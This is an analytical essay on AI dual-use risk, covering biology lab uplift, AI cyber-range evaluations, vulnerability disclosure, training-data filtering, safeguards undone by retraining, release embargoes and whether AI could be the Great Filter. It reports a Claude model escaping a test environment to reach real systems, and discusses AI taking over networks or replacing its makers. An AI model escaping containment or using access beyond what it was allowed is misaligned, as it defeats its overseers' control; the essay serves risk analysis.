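The questions on a written test are clear and usually written by an expert. In a laboratory, a novice first has to notice that something is wrong, work out what matters, and describe it well enough for the AI to help. A novice may also spend a week following a bad answer that a virologist could recognize. In the 2025 trial, people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never uploaded an image.

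Some skills are also hard to convey in words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people.

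Small failures also compound over a long procedure. Suppose it has 20 steps and a person gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. That person would score 90 per cent on a test that marks the steps separately, but would complete the whole procedure on only 12 per cent of attempts. In practice people can repeat a failed step, which improves their chances if they can tell which step failed. Overall success can also rise quickly as accuracy improves. At 99 per cent per step, the person would complete the procedure 82 per cent of the time. A model that made somewhat fewer mistakes could therefore turn a trial with almost no successes into one with many.

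Newer tests are designed to capture more of this everyday difficulty. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41 per cent of the criteria for a good decision. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but they lacked the judgement to use it unprompted.

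The best model did better in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests whether AI can adapt an established laboratory procedure and keep track of the later steps a change affects. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2 per cent, and the other eight models scored between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary work.

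These weaknesses limit AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Many of the LabBench projects aimed to find new drugs, and an AI system that chooses the wrong experiment wastes a medical researcher's time just as it would waste an attacker's.

### How far the medical benefits have come

AI has already given medical researchers many more drug candidates to test. SyntheMol-RL's designers used two collections totaling about 47 billion possible molecules, far more than anyone could make, and their system concentrates on those that are easy to produce. Such a tool can find promising antibiotics, but only laboratory work and trials can show whether they are safe and effective.

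Some drugs designed with AI have been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, had completed a mid-stage trial with 71 patients by 2025. Phage therapy as a whole is at a similar or earlier stage. In August 2026, CAS counted about 96 clinical studies of phage therapy. Of the 71 that stated a phase, 62 were in Phase 1 or Phase 2, which test safety and look for early signs that a treatment works. The studies include a trial of an engineered phage in stem-cell transplant patients, but none tests the Stanford phages.

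According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and only about 7.9 per cent of candidates that enter Phase 1 trials are approved. Better design might raise that share, but patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it helps them.

Scientists report a similar bottleneck in their own work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI has helped less with laboratory work, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For now, many of the benefits are saved time and better starting points.

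### What the evidence says about the three claims

There is good evidence that the same skill can be used to help or harm, particularly in chemistry, where avoiding toxicity requires predicting it. The overlap is less complete in biology. Growing cells and assembling DNA are useful both for gene therapy and for making a dangerous virus, but skill at designing phages does not automatically extend to viruses that infect people, as Evo 2's failure with human viruses showed.

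Nobody has shown that AI's benefits and its destructive power grow at the same rate. The trials with novices measure how much AI helps with tasks that doctors and attackers may both need to do, so they can't show which group gains more. After the design stage, the two groups face different obstacles. An attacker can skip the clinical trials that delay a medicine, but has to obtain materials and work in secret, usually without colleagues to consult. Either the benefits or the dangers could grow faster, depending on which obstacles AI removes first.

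These studies do not support the claim that the harm outweighs the good. Urbina and his colleagues never made their molecules, the phages attack only bacteria, and the DNA companies repaired most of the gap in their screening. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence about the risk of rare ones. If AI caused a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 96 per cent chance of four years without one.

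### From mass casualties to extinction

Even a successful attack could fall far short of what the Great Filter requires. A chemical weapon does not multiply, so killing everyone would take enough of it to reach everyone. A pathogen can spread by itself, which makes it a much more plausible cause of a global catastrophe. Inglesby and Hanke warn of new pathogens that existing countermeasures could not contain. Even such a disease could leave many people alive after killing an enormous number.

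The world has about eight billion people, so a disaster that killed 99 per cent of them would leave 80 million. One that killed 99.9 per cent would leave eight million, which on Bostrom's figures is roughly the world's population ten thousand years ago. A disaster would have to kill 99.9999 per cent to reduce the number to 8,000.

Each further step is probably harder than the last, because the people still alive would increasingly be those who were isolated, had unusual resistance or had taken precautions. Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would not kill people it never reached. An attacker might release several diseases, or a hostile AI might hunt for survivors, but the experiments with novices and drug-discovery software provide no evidence about either. If a few thousand people survived, the catastrophe could be the filter only if their descendants never recovered.

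## What computer security shows

Helpful and harmful uses are much closer in computer security than in biology, where a gene-therapy designer and an attacker may need the same laboratory skills but go on to do different work. Most programs contain vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider do something the makers meant to prevent. Anyone who finds one can repair it or exploit it, and the search is the same either way. AI companies and government testers have published figures for both attack and defence, which makes it easier than in biology to see whether the two advance together.

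### Breaking into networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 per cent of AISI's separate expert-level puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

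The Last Ones was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would get past good defences, so it planned harder ranges. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos had solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to solve.

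AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) in December. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness. The models received only a goal, and they invented and tested their own ways of reaching it.

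| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower (May) | Newer version of Mythos | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate of about 78 per cent, but an attacker can afford some failures at $168 per attempt, since a million dollars would buy about 6,000 attempts.

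*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions. Protective software ran on the network's machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also disabled one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The lack of active defenders may matter most, since a security team would have time to notice an attack that lasts 15 hours.

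Many real networks, unlike Zero Energy, contain neglected old equipment that could make them easier to attack. Zorz notes that a human guide or a bigger budget might have improved the models' results. The router mistake cannot explain all of the advance, because a second evaluator, Irregular, also found a large one on different tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

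These results matter for misalignment as well as misuse. An AI system that can break into a hardened network without human help could, if it pursued goals of its own, take over computers its makers never gave it access to. Anthropic's *Security* page describes a smaller failure of containment, reported in July 2026. In three cases, a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems.

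### Finding and repairing flaws

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, rather than to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme. Within about a month, the organizations had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

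Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has searched this software itself and reported what it found to the maintainers. The figures for 2 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged by AI | 37,966 |
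| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, calls the 217 fixes out of nearly 38,000 findings a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair, because nobody had checked most of those findings or told the maintainers about them. But 217 is only 4 per cent of the flaws marked as disclosed. A later count of 629 fixes, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), raises the share to 12 per cent. The true share may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

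The security researcher Bruce Schneier also found the low number of repairs strange. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave outsiders one chance to check. They rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. These reports had not gone through the human review behind the figures in the table, so the results mostly show how much that review matters.

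Finding software flaws has become easier much faster than checking and fixing them has. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best score on one test of finding flaws rose from under 20 per cent in early 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic says its main constraint is now the number of people who can check the results, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Companies that repair their own code don't have to wait for volunteers, and they used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

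Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to repair. Most of the reported flaws were still unrepaired, so the average probably leaves out the slowest cases. After a repair is released, researchers by convention wait about 45 more days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the repair. The whole process therefore takes roughly two months even when it goes well. It can take much longer for equipment that is hard to update, and one of the repaired flaws was in software that billions of devices use.

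OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar case, in which the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Maintainers and security companies spent two months preparing repairs and other protections. Another firm, Wiz, had found the same flaw independently. OpenAI is now offering defenders $1 billion in credits to use its models, according to its *Daybreak* page.

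If two defenders can find the same flaw, an attacker may find it too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says such rediscoveries are becoming more common as models improve. From January 2027, the company will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them.

There has been no sign of a disaster so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research organization that reviewed the evidence on Mythos, cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities on several tests and its release did not lead to a catastrophe. But VulnCheck's count covers only published flaws, so it could miss flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

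### Why defence could win later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model what happens in ground invasions and attacks on software when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is large enough.

A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, and each side has a chance p of finding any particular one. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. An attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has a probability of p × (1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

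1 − (1 − p × (1 − p))ⁿ

For a program with ten flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker can get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little, the attacker rarely finds anything. When each finds half the flaws, the attacker almost always finds one that the defender missed. When each finds nearly all of them, the defender has already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds.

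AI could push both sides through all of these stages, making software more dangerous at first and later safer than before. Anthropic similarly expects a risky period now and much safer code once developers can catch flaws before they release a program. New programs bring new flaws, but a developer who searches thoroughly can remove them before any attacker sees them.

The simplified model assumes that the defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, which the open-source figures show is far from true. If the defender repairs in time only a share r of the flaws it finds, each flaw is usable with a probability of p × (1 − r × p). When both sides find every flaw, this becomes 1 − r. With ten flaws, each with a 90 per cent chance of being repaired in time, the attacker still gets in 65 per cent of the time, even though the defender finds them all. Raising the chance of timely repair to 99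 per cent would reduce the attacker's chance to about 10 per cent.

### The race to repair one flaw

Suppose a defender has found a flaw, and a repair will take T days to reach users. Attackers are also searching, and would take M days on average to find the flaw. If they are equally likely to find it on each day they search, the chance that they find it before users have the repair is 1 − e^(−T/M).

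| | Attackers' average search (M) | Time until users have the repair (T) | Chance that attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 600 days | 60 days | 10% |
| AI speeds up only the search | 60 days | 60 days | 63% |
| AI speeds up the search and the repair | 60 days | 6 days | 10% |

The 60 days for repair match the two weeks and 45 days described above, but the search times are invented. Only the ratio of T to M matters. If AI makes both the search and the repair ten times as fast, the danger from each flaw stays the same. If it makes only the search ten times as fast, the attackers' chance rises from 10 to 63 per cent, even though the defenders have the same AI.

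A head start helps defenders, which is the reason for giving them new models first. If attackers had to search at the old speed for the first 45 of the 60 days, their chance of finding the flaw in time would be about 28 per cent instead of 63. Defenders would get the full benefit only if they finished the repair before attackers had an equally good model.

Defenders can also avoid the race by removing code that outsiders can reach but users do not need. Constantin (2026), in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, describes Anthropic's effort to do this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works". It protects against flaws nobody has found yet, since an attacker can't exploit code that is no longer there.

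### Factoring records and old keys

RSA, a widely used encryption system, gives each user a public key that contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from a product hundreds of digits long takes an enormous amount of computing. Anyone who recovers them can read messages encrypted with the key or forge its owner's digital signature. Mathematicians test factoring methods on a public list of challenge numbers, and each new record is a mathematical advance that also shows keys of similar length can be broken.

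In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit (250-digit) challenge number. By the standard estimate, factoring a 1024-bit number would take about 200 times as much computing. A well-funded attacker might manage that, so security experts already consider 1024-bit keys too weak.

Factoring a 2048-bit number, the usual minimum for new RSA keys, takes about a billion times as much computation as factoring a 1024-bit one. So if AI made factoring software faster or easier to run, it would threaten older, shorter keys long before current ones, unless it also found a much better factoring method.

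People have known for many years that short keys should be replaced with longer ones. Some old devices still use short keys because nobody has updated the software, or because nobody can. Even years after the owner replaces a key, someone who recorded messages encrypted with it may be able to read those messages by recovering the key's primes.

### Does the lesson carry over to biology?

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software, defenders eventually win because they can usually remove a flaw once they find it. A biologist who discovers how a virus enters human cells cannot update everyone's cells to keep it out. The closest equivalent is a vaccine, which takes much longer. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators in Europe and the United States did not authorize any COVID-19 vaccine until December. Most people in the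 world waited even longer for a dose.

In the simplified model, this means the share of weaknesses repaired in time, r, is close to zero. The chance that an attacker can use a given weakness is then about p, which keeps rising as both sides learn more, so the later period when defence gains the advantage might never arrive. A civilization could therefore use AI to make its computers very secure and still be vulnerable to an engineered disease.

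Some biological defences do work more like software. The clearest case is the programs that check DNA orders. Wittmann and colleagues found a gap in them and repaired most of it with updates. Other defences work against diseases nobody has identified, much as removing unnecessary code can remove flaws nobody has found. Masks and filtered air can block many airborne pathogens, whatever their genes. But people have to manufacture masks and filters and install the filters in buildings, which takes far longer than distributing an update.

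Attackers face more delays in biology too. A model attacking a simulated network can test one idea after another and get each result immediately. Nobody designing a virus to infect people could test it that quickly. These delays could give a civilization years to prepare, but it would have to start before an attacker succeeds, because it cannot restore the people a pandemic has killed the way a company can often rebuild a network from backups.

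## Whether the benefits can be had without the danger

Developers can separate some of AI's useful abilities from its dangerous ones, but every method they have tried sometimes fails. They can leave hazardous material out of a model's training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or restrict who may use it. Governments and suppliers can also control the materials an attacker needs. Separation is harder when the useful and dangerous skills overlap more, so a method that works fairly well for biology may do little to prevent hacking.

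### Leaving hazardous material out of training

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch and withheld text about dual-use biology from some of them. They searched the training data for suspicious keywords and flagged about one document in twelve. In some versions, a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

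The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological weapons, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. The gap was hard to reverse, even with further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Less than a tenth as much training is usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after a model is trained.

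This is the best evidence so far that developers can remove a danger with little loss of the benefits. But the models were small and far weaker than today's best, and the researchers tested them with written questions rather than laboratory work. The models did as well as before on subjects unrelated to the hazard, but some of the questions that measured dangerous knowledge were about the modified viruses used in gene therapy. A model that can't answer them is less useful to someone designing such a therapy, so removing the knowledge mainly hinders the research closest to the danger.

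A filtered model can also use a hazardous fact it never learned if someone supplies the fact or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could read the same search results without AI, which limits how much the model adds. They also suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by keeping hazardous knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only when working for scientists the company trusts. But a superintelligence might not need the database, since it could work out the missing facts from the chemistry and biology it still knew.

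Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how easily further training could undo the exclusion of animal and plant viruses from Evo 2's training data. A little further training on related viruses was enough for Evo 2 to handle a species it had never seen. When a whole genus was missing, the ability was much harder to recover, and in one of two cases it barely improved. Further training also made Evo 2 almost as good at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses as a model trained without the exclusion. Even then, its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.16 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. The tests show that the exclusion is fragile, but not that Evo 2 can design a working human virus.

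The exclusion also made Evo 2 worse at predicting how human viruses behave, which vaccine designers want to know as well.

The ability to hack is harder to remove, because much of it comes with the ability to program. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in November it published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model had become steadily better at hacking during training, though nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both from the training of the version it released, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

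Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to turn a recently disclosed software flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
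| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It doesn't seem to have reduced the model's useful ability much, since the released version scored 65.7 per cent on a programming test for AI models, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent. But most of the danger remained, and anyone who wanted a model slightly better at hacking could download DeepSeek's instead.

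These three cases suggest when removal works. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. Evo 2 learned general patterns in genomes, which carry over to close relatives of the viruses it was trained on. Programming and hacking overlap even more, so a model trained without anything useful to a hacker would be poor at programming.

### Refusals and filters

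Most AI companies leave at least some hazardous knowledge in the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. They often add filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. In principle this preserves more useful ability than removing the knowledge, because the model can help a gene-therapy designer while refusing an attacker. But the two may ask the same question, so a model lenient enough not to frustrate legitimate scientists will also help some attackers. Nearly all the novices in the biology study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

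A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least watch for misuse, improve its filters and ban users, but it can't do this once people have their own copies. A modest amount of further training can undo the safeguards on open models, sometimes by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, a leading safeguard of this kind quickly stopped working, but the models trained on filtered data still lacked the information that the filtering had removed.

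Some open models offer little resistance to misuse in the first place. When British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to help with hacking, it helped without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Using several safeguards together helps if they fail for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues found that a safeguard added after training could stop a model from using hazardous text supplied by a user, which filtering alone could not do. But none of their combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. If three independent safeguards each stopped 90 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. That calculation would greatly overstate the protection against someone who controls the model's weights, because they can attack all its built-in safeguards at once.

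### Giving defenders a head start

Companies can also let defenders use a powerful model before the public gets it. Anthropic did this for software with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has started a similar programme in biology, Rosalind Biodefense, for approved developers and government partners who prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) calls the period before wide release the "embargo window".

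They see an embargo as a partial answer to a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its effects. By the time they do, it has spread too far to control. An embargo gives people a short period in which they know something about the danger and can still act.

How long that period lasts depends partly on how soon somebody publishes an equally capable open model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, though neither completed AISI's hardest one.

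A gap of four to seven months between closed and open models is long enough to repair many software flaws, but much too short to develop a vaccine and protect everyone from a new disease. The gap may be different in biology, but it would have to be several times longer to give defenders the same advantage.

For this reason, Benjamin Trump and colleagues want a biological embargo to last until defenders have finished a stated task, rather than for a fixed number of days. The task might be updating the software that screens DNA orders or checking that a diagnostic test works. They also worry that giving access only to a small circle of favoured partners would leave out much of the relevant expertise, because the people able to judge a biological danger work in hospitals, universities, public-health laboratories and DNA companies in many countries. A company could also use an embargo to keep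 competitors out or to avoid public scrutiny.

### Limits on open weights

Keeping weights private would give defenders more time and prevent users from retraining the model, but it would also take away benefits. With an open model, a hospital can keep its data on its own computers, a company can adapt the model to an unusual task, and outside researchers can study how it works. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, for example by letting them check old software that rarely gets a security review.

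Moonshot's rule is a compromise. According to Maier, the company does not want open models to extend what AI can do in hacking. The company says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, an open model would never be the first to introduce a new danger, but it could make that danger available to everyone a few months later. Moonshot also judges its own compliance, partly with an in-house test.

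Nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. A single release makes the model's abilities available to everyone, so a limit on open weights has to bind every capable developer in every country. The limit also has to keep working as computers and training methods improve, because more groups will be able to train such a model themselves.

### Controls on materials

Controls on materials, such as limits on enriched uranium and the screening of DNA orders, can work even when everyone knows how to make a weapon. They also restrict beneficial uses relatively little, because a licensed laboratory can still buy what it needs. They fail when a weapon needs only common materials, or when an attacker can make the scarce ones without being noticed.

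Controls on materials did not stop the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Nielsen describes how it grew to more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and how its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. He cites a historian's statement that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens, because it lacked the competence to spread the poison effectively. Nielsen fears that AI could supply that competence to similar groups.

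Attackers who use AI to break into computers need hardly any materials except computing power. Governments can watch for the huge data centres that train the most powerful models, but an attacker can rent enough computing power to run such a model without standing out from ordinary customers.

### Developing protection first

Bostrom has long advocated differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. A civilization that followed this policy would only have to postpone a dangerous technology until it had a defence, rather than give it up forever.

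Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, explains why the order in which technologies arrive can matter. An effective missile shield would have different consequences if countries built it before, rather than after, they had large numbers of long-range missiles. A technology could therefore be a recipe for ruin or a manageable problem, depending on which other technologies came first.

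Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people had invented. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he thinks is logically possible but implausible. The only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to such a recipe. Changing the order of inventions would not help, because no later invention would provide a defence.

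The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which technologies are protective. The mathematician John von Neumann made it in a 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Nielsen quotes at length. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that one could never "separate the lions from the lambs", and that most first guesses about a technology's effects were wrong. He offered no general solution and recommended only patience, flexibility and intelligence in dealing with each problem as it came.

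The missile shield shows how hard it can be to separate safe technologies from dangerous ones. It is meant to protect people, but a country that trusts its shield might feel safe enough to strike first, a danger Bostrom describes. Some people hope that connecting brains to computers would help humans keep up with superintelligence, but Nielsen warns that this could create new opportunities for misuse. Even research with no military purpose can produce something dangerous. In the 2000s, scientists accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed vaccinated mice.

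Von Neumann's objection is strongest for technologies with many uses, and AI has more uses than almost any other technology. The objection is much weaker for narrow protective measures such as air filters, masks and the removal of unnecessary computer code. It is hard to see how anyone could use these to end a civilization, and a government can pay for them without first classifying every future invention as beneficial or dangerous. But such measures protect only against dangers people can already imagine, and a recipe for ruin might be one that nobody has imagined.

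### The rules in December 2026

The main US federal measures on these dangers are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a way for companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. The order deals with hacking, and Benjamin Trump and colleagues think 30 days is useful for software but a poor guide to how long biological preparations take.

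On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In early December they agreed to dates for implementing it. By 31 December 2026, each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

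A company that misses these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells such audits and so has an interest in stricter rules for them.

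Audits could show whether a company has the safeguards it claims, but they can't make those safeguards work on a model that others have downloaded and altered. The accord also does not cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose open models are among the most capable at hacking.

Some rules elsewhere are binding. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks, even if they publish the weights. Nearly every country has joined the international treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. But these treaties are about weapons rather than AI models that might help someone design one, and the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors to check that countries obey it.

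### How much separation would be enough

No existing method would let a civilization use superintelligence safely forever, but even partial protection could greatly improve its chances of lasting until it has settled other planets.

Garrett's figures require AI to eliminate all but about one civilization in 100 million within 200 years. A constant danger of about 9 per cent a year would produce that result. If safeguards divide the yearly danger by k, the chance of surviving the whole period rises from S to S^(1/k), because the small yearly improvements multiply.

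| Effect of safeguards on the yearly danger | Chance of surviving 200 years |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| Cut to a half | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cut to a quarter | 1 in 100 |
| Cut to a tenth | 1 in 6 |

If every civilization only halved the danger, 10,000 of Garrett's 100 million would survive. Even if only three in a million separated the benefits from the danger well enough to survive, 300 civilizations would still be able to settle the galaxy. Dual use would then reduce the number of civilizations by about five and a half powers of ten. On Garrett's figures, AI must reduce it by eight, so dual use could not be the whole filter.

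The calculation assumes that safeguards can reduce the danger. If the laws of nature allowed a dominant recipe for ruin, and superintelligence always led people to it quickly, then filtered training data, audits and a few months' head start would make little difference. Only civilizations that stopped the research in time or had already spread beyond the recipe's reach would survive. The experiments in chemistry, biology and computer security provide no evidence that such a recipe exists. Anyone who claims that dual use explains the whole silence would have to show that the recipe exists and that almost every civilization finds it before its first colony can survive alone.

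## Whether the machines would stay unseen

An AI that replaced its makers and then settled the galaxy could not explain the Great Silence. Garrett and Bailey both face this problem, which other writers had pointed out more than a decade earlier.

### How the objection developed

Hanson (2010) warned in *Beware future filters* that humanity has less than a 1 per cent chance of expanding if even a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, lies ahead.

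The next day the researcher Katja Grace explained, in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, why AI was a poor candidate for a late filter. (A light cone is the region that something travelling at the speed of light could reach.) Some disasters are too big to be filters. If another civilization had set off one that destroyed space itself, we would not be here. Other disasters kill humans, or destroy most of what they value, without preventing space colonization. Grace put superintelligent AI in this group because it would presumably be better at colonizing space than humans are. She also included repressive totalitarian states, since they too could colonize space.

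Hanson made the same point about AI in a parenthesis: the disaster behind the silence "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis built on that remark in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI able to destroy its makers could also spread beyond their planet.
2. At least a few such AIs would do so.
3. Astronomers would see them, or they would already have reached us.
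4. Astronomers see nothing of the kind, and nobody has reached us.
5. AI that outlives its makers is therefore not what stops most civilizations.

This argument is a serious problem for Garrett's scenario in which the superintelligence survives, but not for his automated war, in which the machines are destroyed along with their makers. If AI replaced all of his 100 million civilizations, and only one AI in a million expanded, 100 AIs would have had the chance to fill the galaxy.

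Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Anders Sandberg on how a civilization could spread between galaxies, argued in August 2014 that either the Great Filter is early or AI is hard. If AI could easily colonize the universe, whatever keeps the universe empty must stop civilizations before they build it. If AI is also easy to build, humanity must be close to doing so, and most of the filter must be behind us.

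In 2014 it was easier to believe that AI is hard than it is now. No current AI system could run an industry in space, but some can already break into a hardened computer network without help. Armstrong's choice leaves a gap, since a filter could stop a civilization after it reaches our stage but before it builds an AI that can colonize space. An engineered pandemic might be such a filter, though it would have to stop almost every civilization in that short period.

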